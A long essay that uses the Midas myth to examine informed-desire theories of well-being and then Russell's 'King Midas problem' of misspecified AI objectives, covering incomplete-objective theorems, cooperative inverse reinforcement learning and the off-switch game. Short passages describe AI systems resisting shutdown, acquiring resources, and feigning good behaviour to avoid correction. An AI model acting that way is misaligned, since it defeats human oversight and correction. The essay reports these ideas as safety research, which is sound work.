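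But a little information can make a choice worse. Suppose Midas is hesitating between the golden touch and a room full of gold, and someone tells him only that thieves break into rooms full of gold. He is now more likely to choose the touch and starve. So the theorist has to say which facts count, without selecting them because they lead to the right choice. One possibility is to count a desire only if learning further facts would not reverse it. If fear of thieves makes Midas want the touch, that desire fails the test, because he would lose it on learning that the touch would turn his bread to gold. His desire to refuse the touch would then probably pass, since it is hard to think of a further fact that would reverse it.

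### Whether the advisor wishes you well

Many theorists ask what your informed self would want for you as you are, because an informed Griffin might want caviar for himself that the actual Griffin would hate. Heathwood objects that your informed self might despise you. Griffin's informed self might find the actual Griffin's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and think, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me." Midas-Plus has more reason than most to feel contempt, because Midas was offered anything in the world and didn't consider that he would need to eat. He might agree with Ovid that Midas deserves what he gets. If he therefore wanted Midas to have the golden touch, the theory would imply that the golden touch was good for Midas.

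Shemmer thinks the difficulty would remain even if the advisor felt no contempt. If John wants his neighbor to sweep their shared path more often, it doesn't follow that sweeping more would be good for the neighbor. An informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for you is in much the same position as John. We trust the informed self only because we assume that people have some goodwill towards themselves.

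A theorist could make good will part of the definition. Richard Arneson suggested stipulating that the advisor's only aim is to advance the well-being of the person advised. But Heathwood and Shemmer both point out that this is circular. Written out, the definition becomes:

- X is good for Midas if and only if an informed person who wants what is good for Midas would want him to have X.

This may well be true, but nobody could use it to find out what is good for Midas unless they already knew. The theorist could avoid the circle by saying that a benevolent advisor wants Midas to satisfy as many of his actual desires as possible, giving more weight to the stronger ones. But then the advisor would just be doing Heathwood's sum, and the theory would be an actual-desire theory to which the advisor adds nothing.

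A better reply is to follow Railton's own wording and ask what the informed person would want if he were to find himself in the other's place. Midas-Plus then has a selfish reason to care about bread, because he would have to eat it himself. This removes most of the worry, since few people who expected to wake up as Midas would want the golden touch. But it doesn't guarantee the right answer. The advisor in Heathwood's example would rather die than live as such a person, and a very proud Midas-Plus might feel the same about becoming a man who prefers Pan's piping.

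Shemmer instead restricts the advisor to advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. Someone the person has good reason to trust must be able to see why the advice makes sense. Suppose your informed self has a religious conversion, which the facts allow but don't require, and now wants you to convert too. You have no good reason to follow, so the advice doesn't count. The advice "Don't make that wish, because your bread will turn to gold" easily meets this restriction. Shemmer thinks this is the only version of Railton's view that gives coherent and definite answers, but he concludes that it doesn't match what we ordinarily mean by well-being, so we have to give up either the theory or our intuitions.

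Even if your informed self means well, you may also not care what it wants for you. Rosati raises this objection because she holds that your good must connect with what you care about. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self has empathy, because it has to feel the friends' discomfort in order to understand it. If she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what her informed self wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the chocolate pie.

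Rosati doubts how far this goes. According to Shemmer, she thinks the informed self need not be the same person as you in the ordinary sense, as long as their point of view addresses the concerns that made you want advice. In a related argument, Rosati holds that the theory identifies people with their current motivations, and so can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among their motivations. Sarch (2010) rejects the starting point, arguing that none of Rosati's five arguments for tying a person's good to what they can care about succeeds. Desire theorists can't use his reply so freely, because that tie drew many of them to desire theories.

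Midas is in a better position than the tactless friend, because Midas-Plus doesn't need any feelings that Midas lacks. Midas-Plus objects to the golden touch because of hunger and thirst, and by dinner Midas objects to it for the same reasons, without any advice.

### Why information should matter at all

Even if we could describe the advisor without any of these problems, David Enoch would still ask why a desire theorist is entitled to consult one. In *Why idealize?* (2005), he compares informing people's desires to looking after a watch. It makes sense to check that the watch's battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery wouldn't matter, because the watch would always be right.

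According to desire theorists, wanting a thing is what makes it good for you. If so, it is hard to see why it should matter whether Midas was thinking clearly when he wanted the golden touch. We would have a good reason to correct his desires if something else, such as his need for food, already made the wish bad for him. But then his informed desires would only indicate what was good for him rather than make it good, and desire theories would be false.

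Enoch concludes that desire theorists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count actual desires, but he thinks doing so gives hopeless answers. Informed desires give better answers, but he thinks the only good reasons for preferring them are reasons to give up desire theories. He doesn't accept that the better answers are enough to justify using informed desires, because people could construct many different theories to fit the same answers. He also isn't persuaded by Lewis's point that in ordinary life we trust our desires more after imagining things fully. Enoch thinks we do this because we ordinarily assume that what is good is an independent fact, and that imagining things clearly helps us find it.

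Enoch agrees that his arguments don't work against a theorist who openly says that our ordinary idea of value is confused and offers an improved one to replace it. As Sobel points out, most well-known defenders of informed desires, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so this exception covers much of what Enoch set out to criticize.

Sobel also thinks Enoch missed a reason for informing desires. In a careful test of which ice cream you like best, the organizers would clean your palate between flavors, vary the order, and make sure you were equally hungry each time. These steps would only ensure that you were reacting to the ice cream and not to something else, such as the taste of toothpaste. The organizers could take them without any idea which flavor would win, and without thinking that there was a right answer apart from your liking.

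According to Sobel, information likewise makes a desire more genuinely a desire for its object. If you want something only because you have a false picture of it, your desire is in a sense not for that thing as it really is. People often say afterwards that they didn't "really" want it. So someone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good already has a reason to prefer informed desires.

This describes Ovid's Midas well. He imagined having golden apples on the table and eating dinner as usual, which isn't what Bacchus gave him. It fits the cherry pie less well, because the man with the allergy may know exactly how the pie will taste. Sobel has to count the later illness as part of what eating the pie would be like within the man's life. That is reasonable when someone is choosing between lives, but it seems a stretch to say that the man didn't really want the pie.

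Sobel also argues, against Enoch, that if defenders of informed desires had wanted to rig the theory to produce answers they already believed, they would hardly have chosen a standard whose results are so hard to know. This argument is less convincing in Midas's case. It may be hard to know which career an informed person would want, but everybody knows what an informed Midas would say about golden bread, so his case can't show whether the theory was rigged.

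Enoch also thinks that only actual desires connect a person's good to that person in the way desire theorists want. Sobel finds this exaggerated. Butter pecan ice cream suits you if you would love it once you tried it, even if you don't want it now, and most visitors to a town are happy to ask the locals about restaurants. Enoch defends his view against Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

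A desire theorist can avoid the argument by appealing to actual rather than idealized desires. Heathwood takes this view, since on his theory the golden touch is already bad for Midas if it frustrates enough of his later desires. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, describes a 2019 paper in which he also argued that desire theorists and other subjectivists needn't idealize, though he rejects subjectivism himself because he thinks it has implausible implications for newborn infants. Dorsey, by contrast, argues that subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose, and that both sides have overlooked how many purposes idealization can serve.

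Sobel's best case for informed desires is probably one where the desire is missing. He imagines that he has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it if he tried it. Eating some would surely be good for him, though it wouldn't satisfy any desire he has now. Heathwood's theory also implies that it would be good for him, because it counts the desire to go on tasting pineapple that he will have once he takes a mouthful. The actual-desire and informed-desire theories therefore give the same verdict on the pineapple, as they mostly do on Midas. They differ on Midas's happy morning, and on the wish as a whole if Bacchus rescues him on the first evening. Those verdicts seem too uncertain to justify taking on all the problems of the ideal advisor.

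### Fumagalli's defense of informed preferences

Roberto Fumagalli thinks these problems count only against requiring perfect information. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), he rejects "ideal" preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. He defends "informed" preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgment about the choice in front of them. He also requires some consistency. For example, if you prefer wine to water and water to liquid gold, you should prefer wine to liquid gold. Both requirements come in degrees, and how much someone needs to know can depend on the choice.

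Fumagalli answers five objections, mostly from economists and philosophers of economics. Some of these critics say there is no perfectly rational agent inside each of us whose preferences we could consult. If informed preferences are merely hypothetical, they may have little to do with the actual person. Mario Rizzo, in a 2025 work that Fumagalli cites, calls the connection "tenuous." Fumagalli replies that a theorist can say when a preference counts as informed without supposing that anyone has an inner agent. He draws on the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as better for a person if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Bernheim sets aside choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake. A person makes such a mistake when they describe an option to themselves in a way that conflicts with information they have, and would have chosen differently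 if they hadn't. Midas's wish is a fairly clear example, since he knew that he ate with his hands and mouth.

Even if people have informed preferences, economists may be unable to work out what they are, because the evidence often fits several answers. Fumagalli replies that economists can use many kinds of evidence besides choices. Eye-tracking can show whether people looked at all the options, and factual questions can show whether they understood them. When people will pay different amounts for the same thing depending on how it is described, economists can at least set upper and lower limits on its value to them. This reply is fairly strong for ordinary choices and stronger still for Midas, because Bacchus could have asked him whether he wanted his food to turn to gold.

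Two of the objections are less relevant to Midas. Writers use "preference" for patterns of choice, mental attitudes and dispositions, and critics want Fumagalli to pick one meaning. He thinks different meanings can suit different purposes. Other critics say preferences result from reasoning about deeper desires, so economists should study those desires directly. Fumagalli replies that economists can separate basic preferences from those that depend on beliefs. He adds that theories about deeper desires have similar problems, because what someone fundamentally wants is often vague.

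Critics such as Kraut and Hausman raise the remaining and most serious objection, that wanting something doesn't make it good for you, however well informed you are. Fumagalli answers that his theory leaves room for many particular goods, and that people can accept it without a complete list of them. He accepts that philosophers disagree about some cases, but says many are not in dispute and that rival theories have disputed cases of their own. His reply shows that a few strange examples needn't make economists abandon informed preferences, which was largely his aim. But it doesn't answer the critics' claim, and a miser who passes all of Fumagalli's tests is a good reason to take that claim seriously.

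### The miser who knows everything

The miser knows that he will starve, feels how thirsty he is, and still prefers his gold, so he meets the information requirement. He also meets the consistency requirement. He prefers gold to dinner and dinner to an empty plate, and nobody could use these preferences to trick him into a series of trades that left him with nothing.

The only thing left to tell Midas is that gold isn't worth starving for. But this is a value judgment, which informed-desire theorists have to exclude. Heathwood reports a suspicion that some of them include such judgments without noticing. They hope that nobody who was fully informed would want to torture kittens or spend their life counting blades of grass, but it is hard to see which fact would end such desires. They may be assuming that becoming informed includes losing the desire for anything that isn't worth having.

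A theorist could say instead that the miser's desires don't count if he formed them in poverty. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when someone has formed it to fit bad circumstances such as oppression, and many take these preferences as a reason to idealize. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, disagrees. He argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace such attitudes, and that a subjectivist who leaves them alone can still explain why these people's well-being isn't limited to getting what they have learned to want. An additive theorist could say that the miser would gain a great deal if he came to enjoy music and friends as well. That is sensible if he was deprived, but it gives no reason to take away his gold if he never comes to enjoy anything else.

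The main rival theories give different answers about him, although they agree about Ovid's Midas:

| Theory | Ovid's Midas at dinner | The miser, starving with his gold |
|---|---|---|
| Informed-desire theory | Badly off | Well off while he lasts |
| Hedonism | Badly off | Badly off only if his suffering outweighs his delight |
| Objective-list theory | Badly off, if health is on the list | Badly off, if health counts for enough |
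| Hybrid theory | Badly off | Badly off, if he still wants to eat |

Hedonism is less help against the miser than it first seems. If his delight in the gold has an intensity of 30 and his suffering from hunger and thirst has an intensity of 18, he is 12 points ahead each day, as he was when we added up his desires. A hedonist may be right that these numbers are probably wrong because dying of thirst is agonizing, but a desire theorist can say the same, since someone in agony badly wants it to stop. Some hedonists think a pleasant experience is just one that you want to be having, and Heathwood notes that their view may collapse into a desire theory. Hedonism does better with the fed miser. If the miser enjoys his dinner and forgets about gold for the evening, a hedonist can say he is having a good evening, whereas a desire theorist who doesn't require awareness may still say that his longing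 for gold makes it worse.

An objective-list theorist can say, as most people want to, that the miser needs water whatever he thinks. How firmly they can say this depends on what else is on the list. Lin is inclined towards an objective-list theory, but thinks the correct list plausibly includes something like getting what you want or achieving your goals. On such a list, the miser's gold does him some good and his failing health does him harm, and the theorist still has to decide which matters more. If health always matters more, the theory has awkward results for people who knowingly risk their health for something they love, such as mountaineers.

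Desire theorists often defend their view by pointing to results like this, or to the example of the friend who keeps taking you to the opera. Plant warns that they will find it harder than they expect to show that objective theories have worse implications than their own. He thinks people should be ready to give up subjective theories for an objective one, though he doesn't say which. The miser example gives him some support, because it is much less uncomfortable to say that water is good for someone dying of thirst than to say that opera is good for someone who will always hate it.

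Hybrid theorists count only what is both wanted and worth having. If a heap of gold that nobody can spend is worth nothing, it adds nothing to the miser's score. His desires for food and drink still count, so he scores −18 a day while he starves and +18 when he is fed. Most people would give this answer, and nothing counts as good for him unless he wants it. But the answer holds only if he still wants to eat. If he became so absorbed in his gold that he lost all interest in food and drink, dinner would no longer benefit him on a hybrid theory, and only the objective-list theorist could still say that it would.

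## How the myth became a warning about machine objectives

Midas tells a god what he wants, and the god grants exactly that. People who build machines are often in a similar position, because they have to write down a goal for a system that will pursue it as written. Largely because of Stuart Russell, who calls this the "King Midas problem," researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use the story to explain how pursuing a goal as written can go wrong.

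### Wiener's tales

The warning about machine objectives is older than its connection with Midas. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He was worried about machines that learn. A checkers machine could already beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and Wiener thought that learning machines might act faster than their owners could understand what they were doing.

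He gives the example of a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy. A machine for fighting a push-button war would be more dangerous. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, since humanity would probably not survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive.

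Wiener concludes that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." He compares such machines to magic that takes people literally, but he doesn't mention Midas. In one of his tales, the sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In another, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw," a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener also includes the genie and the fisherman from the *Arabian Nights*, which is an odd choice because that genie has vowed to kill the man who frees him and isn't carrying out anybody's wish.

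### Russell's Midas

Russell brought up Midas in November 2014, in a comment on the website Edge. He was discussing *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that much of the talk about machines taking over resembles religious mythology. Lanier said that if somebody invented cheap killer drones, the drones would be the problem, and it would hardly matter whether terrorists or an algorithm sent them out.

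In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) worries about how machines make decisions. A system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the rest to extreme values. If we care about one of those, the result may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." A longer extract in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* includes a second concern, that a capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources because both would help it complete its task.

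The problem had its name by December 2016. Interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell describes a robot that brilliantly pursues the wrong objective until it destroys mankind, and calls this "the old King Midas problem." Conn adds a household example, in which a robot asked to make a high-protein dinner finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat.

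In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose we really desire and adds that, as Midas found out, "getting what one asks for is not always a good thing." He complains that AI researchers, like economists and statisticians, study how to achieve objectives but have little to offer on how to choose them. In a clip from the AI Podcast, *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, Russell explains that Midas supplies the objective, the gods are the machine, and Midas dies of "misery and starvation" after his food, drink and family turn to gold.

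Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, credits the name "King Midas problem" to Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, although Russell was using the name by 2016. In notes for a podcast with Russell, the careers organization 80,000 Hours mentioned Midas alongside YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which reportedly nudged people towards extreme political views because that kept them watching.

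*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) applies the Midas comparison to what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to optimize. A powerful enough optimizer will exploit any difference between the objective they wrote and the goal they had in mind.

### Why the omitted variables go to extremes

A small example with two variables, gold and food, shows how this happens. Suppose that Midas has ten units of resources to divide between gold (*g*) and food (*f*), and that the true value of a division to him is:

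value = √g + 3√f

Each extra unit of gold or food adds less than the one before because of the square roots, and the 3 makes food matter more to Midas than gold.

| Division | Gold | Food | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| All food | 0 | 10 | about 9.5 |
| Even | 5 | 5 | about 8.9 |
| Mostly gold | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| All gold | 10 | 0 | about 3.2 |

A machine told to maximize gold picks the last division, which is the worst in the table. Its objective gives food zero weight, so turning any remaining food into gold raises its score. When Midas has 9.9 units of gold and 0.1 of food, his division is worth about 4.1. Converting the remaining food gives him about 1 percent more gold but destroys more than a fifth of that value.

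This happens only because gold and food compete for the same ten units. If the food came from a separate supply that nobody could turn into gold, making more gold would not reduce it, which is one reason Russell says "often." The machine also has to be capable. If it started from the best division and could convert only four units of food, it would stop at the even split, and Midas would lose very little.

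It also matters which variable the objective leaves out. A machine told to maximize food, with no mention of gold, would have an equally incomplete objective, but it would choose the all-food division, which is worth almost as much to Midas as the best one.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. They begin with Midas, whose wish they call an "incomplete" representation of his actual desires, and then set up a model of a person and a robot. They assume that:

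- The person cares about several attributes of the world, each of which has a lowest possible value.
- The person's utility is continuous, and it goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited. A cost function, which is also continuous and goes up with every attribute, determines which states of the world are feasible.
- The robot's objective goes up with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
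- The robot keeps improving its score until it gets as close as it can to the highest feasible one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value. If any food were left, the robot could give up a little of it, spend the freed resources on gold and score higher, so it couldn't have reached its best state. They say that this isn't surprising and may not be bad for the person, since the lowest possible value of an attribute might be quite tolerable.

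Their main theorem, about when the result is bad, depends on a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level.

If the condition holds at every level, a robot with any incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility to or below any level you name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so this outcome is not guaranteed if the condition fails.

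The first result describes Midas exactly, but because of the proviso, the main theorem doesn't imply that his losses are unlimited. In the example above, food can't fall below zero, so the value can't fall below about 3.2. For the theorem to imply unlimited losses, the objective would have to leave out something that can keep getting worse, such as a debt.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so they tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, the total value of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers include. Someone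 who checked the system early would think it was working well, as Midas thought of his wish while he was turning twigs and stones to gold.

### What other researchers have added

The theorem may not explain much about ordinary cases. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) quotes Russell's comment about Midas as the intuition behind the theorem, but argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

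It is too weak because a lower limit can protect people. In Neth's example, we care equally about happiness and beauty, but a machine maximizes only happiness and leaves us with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If we started with two units of each, we are slightly better off, but if we started with three of each, we have lost a good deal. The all-gold division is likewise a disaster for Midas because he started with an even split, though it would be an improvement for somebody who started with nothing.

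Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth thinks it is obvious that incomplete objectives can do harm even if there is such a limit. His alternative starts from the states in which true utility is highest. If some omitted feature is above its minimum in all of those states, a machine that drives every omitted feature to its minimum can't reach any of them. Midas's best division includes nine units of food, so a machine that leaves him none doesn't give him the best result.

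An objective can also include everything that people care about and still lead to a bad result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that trading one good against another at the wrong rate is enough. Suppose that Midas's machine maximizes 2*g* + *f*. Food now counts, but a unit of gold counts twice as much, so the machine still converts all the food into gold and leaves Midas with a value of about 3.2. In general, if there is a bad state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective that includes every attribute will lead to it.

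Agreement about most outcomes doesn't guarantee safety either. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. It scores three settings exactly as people would, but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. Midas's wish has a similar fault, since it suits him when he touches twigs, stones and clods of earth but fails when he touches bread. Cross and colleagues note that they have proved only that such objectives exist, not how likely training is to produce them.

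Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of machines exploiting loopholes in their objectives have been harmless. But they give conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes, rather than the actions that produce them, leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want to prevent this by improving the objective. An incompetent agent is safe under the same conditions. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, will probably just fall over. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

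Some errors in an objective are even useful. In one common training method, a system gradually shifts towards outputs that score well, and it can get stuck on mediocre ones for a very long time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that wrongly giving a mediocre output a low score can help the system reach a good one much sooner. The Midas story is a good reason to ask what an objective leaves out, but it doesn't show that every inaccurate objective does harm.

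### What changed in the borrowing

People who use the story in AI usually kill Midas. He starves in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version and dies in Heylighen's, as he does when Russell tells the story on the podcast. In Ovid, Bacchus takes the gift back as soon as Midas asks. Ovid's Midas therefore has a working off switch, whereas Wiener's warning is about machines that we can't stop in time. Someone who wants to illustrate that danger has to leave out the rescue or use the sorcerer's apprentice. (The relatives who turn to gold in Russell's versions go back to Hawthorne.)

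The golden touch also differs from an optimizer because it changes only what Midas touches. An oak tree on the other side of Phrygia is safe from it, but a machine that maximized gold would find the tree and convert it. The machine might even keep Midas well fed if it needed his hands to make more gold. The myth is a good illustration of a wish that leaves something out. It doesn't illustrate the search for ever more extreme ways to fulfil the wish, which causes most of the harm in Russell's argument.

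Bacchus also resembles a worrying kind of machine in that he grants the wish even though he understands it is a mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same possibility for AI, which might recognize what people really want and still follow the objective they gave it. A machine that understood what Midas really wanted would help him only if it also acted on that understanding.

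Midas gets the power he asked for, but a machine that learns its behavior may not adopt the goal its designers train it on. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also describes the worry that a trained system could develop a different goal and then behave well to avoid correction, which has no parallel in the myth.

### Three gaps between a wish and a good life

Russell's moral is that you get what you ask for, not what you want. On this reading, Midas's wish went wrong because his words didn't match his desires. But a wish can also go wrong when it accurately states what the person wants, either because they want the wrong thing out of ignorance or because even their informed desires are bad for them.

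| Gap | What it would mean for Midas | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Between words and desire | He wants a few golden ornaments but asks for everything he touches to turn to gold | Better wording, or a listener who knows what he means |
| Between desire and informed desire | He wants everything he touches to turn to gold because he hasn't thought about bread | Reminding him about bread |
| Between informed desire and well-being | He has thought about bread and prefers to starve with his gold | Nothing he could learn about bread or gold |

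Russell's moral does not threaten desire theories of well-being, because the objection to those theories requires that Midas did want what he got. Midas's mistake must therefore lie in the difference between what he desired and what he would have desired if he had been informed.

Some retellings in AI make Midas even less useful to the critic. In Heylighen's version, Midas values wealth and chooses gold as the most concrete measure of it. This makes him much like the buyer, whose desire for gold is only instrumental and so doesn't count on most desire theories. But mistaking a means for an end can be serious for a machine. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a simple case in which slightly confusing a person's means with their ends makes a machine perform very badly by that person's standards.

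Ovid's text mostly supports the critic's reading, since Midas longs for the gold and is thrilled to get it. He keeps rejoicing after an apple turns to gold, although he can no longer eat it. When he begs for help, he admits he has done wrong and doesn't complain that Bacchus misunderstood him. Bacchus is sorry that Midas did not seek something better, so he faults the choice rather than the wording.

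Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can still be right that the wish was incomplete. Midas wanted the golden touch and also wanted to keep eating, but he didn't notice that he couldn't have both. His words accurately expressed one of his desires and left out others. Russell's "not what you want" is therefore too strong for Ovid's Midas, who got one thing he badly wanted and lost several others.

Russell's later remarks are about more than bad wording. In the 2016 interview, he says that what we ask for is evidence of what we really want, "but it's not ground truth." He imagines a robot that answers Midas, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" The robot is reminding Midas of a fact he has overlooked, which would change what he wants. It adds that he wouldn't like the result, and suggests that he point at the things he wants turned to gold and say a magic word. Russell's phrase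 "what we really want" covers both a desire that Midas has expressed badly and one he would have if he considered that his food would turn to gold. Wiener's "the purpose which we really desire" can be read in the same two ways.

The two mistakes need different solutions, even though in both cases the machine shouldn't take the request literally. If Midas has only misspoken, a machine that could read his mind would know what to do. If he really does want everything he touches to turn to gold, the same machine would find that desire in his mind and might grant the wish, as Bacchus did. To refuse it, the machine would have to give weight to his desire to eat, or work out what he would want if he had considered that his food would turn to gold too.

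The gap between informed desire and well-being is outside all of this mathematics, because the models start with a true utility function and don't explain what makes it the right one. Neth says that it could represent moral, aesthetic or prudential value, and that for his purposes it doesn't matter which. For the miser, who knows he will starve and still prefers his gold, suppose that the true function is just his informed preferences, and that they reverse the weights in the earlier example:

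value = 3√g + √f

The miser's best division is nine units of gold and one of food, which he values at 10. A machine told to maximize gold gives him ten units of gold and no food, which he values at about 9.5. By his own standards, this result is almost perfect, even though he is starving. If the machine's objective also included food, with exactly the weight the miser gives it, he would get one unit of food.

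## Applying the informed-desire remedy to machines

Many desire theorists deal with Midas's wish by asking what he would have wanted if he had considered that his food would turn to gold. A machine would need a way to learn a person's informed desires, because nobody can type them into a program. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, rather than have a fixed objective, and should treat their behavior as evidence of what they want. He counts almost anything as behavior, including choices, commands, requests, permissions and doing nothing. The machine would then treat a wish as further evidence and would not have to carry it out as worded.

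### A game between a person and a robot

Russell and three colleagues had already turned this idea into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an existing method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot works out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. A robot that simply copied the goal would see you make coffee every morning and end up wanting coffee for itself. They therefore describe a game with these rules:

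- A person and a robot act in the same world, and each sees what the other does.
- A reward function scores what happens. It depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that represents what the person cares about.
- The person knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is.
- Both of them receive the person's reward.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one example, each paperclip is worth θ to a woman and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

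Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she did so learns only that θ is below 0.5. If it began by treating all values of θ as equally likely, it acts on the average of those that remain, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on what she makes herself and gains 4.1 on what the robot makes.

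People who understand their own preferences can therefore do better by teaching them to a machine than by acting as they normally would. Midas can't teach Bacchus this way because he doesn't realize there is anything to explain.

### The golden loaf

Suppose Bacchus thinks it 90 percent likely that Midas wants gold no matter what he must give up for it, as the miser does, and 10 percent likely that Midas has overlooked food. Granting the wish is worth 10 in the first case and −100 in the second. Refusing is worth 0.

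Bacchus can also try to learn more before he decides. Asking "Are you sure?" lowers the payoff by 1, and so does showing Midas a loaf of bread that has turned to gold. A Midas who has overlooked food will be horrified by the loaf, and Bacchus can then give him something safer, with a payoff of 5.

| What Bacchus does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 |
| Grants the wish | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 |
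| Asks "Are you sure?" and then refuses | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" and then grants the wish | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Shows Midas the loaf and then decides | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 8.5 |

Hawthorne's stranger asks Midas whether the gold will satisfy him, but the question is useless because Midas says yes whether or not it will. Russell's imaginary robot asks a better question: whether Midas means to include his food, drink and relatives. This alerts him to the consequences of his wish, as the loaf does when it turns to gold.

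A vague question can be worth asking if it sometimes makes people think. Suppose "Are you sure?" led half of those who had overlooked food to change their minds. Bacchus could then grant the wish to anyone who still said yes, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) + 0.05 × 5 − 1 = 3.25. This is better than refusing, though much worse than showing Midas the loaf.

If Bacchus could not learn more, his uncertainty would make no practical difference, because he would refuse the wish just as he would if he were certain it was worth −1. Russell makes the same point about machines, saying that a machine's uncertainty about what people want changes its behavior only when it can get more evidence.

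Bacchus also needs the right kind of evidence. Both kinds of Midas want the golden touch when they ask for it, so Bacchus could understand that desire perfectly and still not know whether to grant it. Ten days of feasting would show him that Midas likes food, but a man who wants gold at any cost may eat just as heartily. If Bacchus could measure how strongly Midas wanted each thing, he could do the additive theorist's sum and wouldn't need the loaf. But it is hard to measure how much a man wants food when he isn't thinking about it. Bacchus can learn from the loaf what Midas wants once he is informed.

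### Letting Midas change his mind

Bacchus could also grant the wish and let Midas cancel it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or leave the person free to stop it. The robot has a reason to leave the person in control if it is uncertain what they want and they are at least somewhat rational.

Before dinner, both kinds of Midas approve of the wish, so waiting for his approval is worth −1, the same as granting it straight away. By dinner, however, a Midas who had overlooked food will object. Suppose that Bacchus takes the gift back as soon as Midas asks, as he does in Ovid, and that a spoiled dinner is worth −10. The average is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, nearly as good as showing him the loaf.

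The remedy works only if Bacchus takes Midas's objection seriously. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain about what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational. If Bacchus were sure that Midas wanted gold whatever the consequences, he might dismiss Midas's pleas at dinner as a moment of weakness.

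### What kind of mistake Midas makes

In the basic game, the person knows what they value. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the person a "full information agent" and use this property to make the game much easier to solve. Their method also allows for a person who isn't perfectly rational. Midas knows that he likes food, but he makes his wish without taking into account that his touch will turn bread to gold. Russell notes that researchers have extended the game to people who don't know their own preferences.

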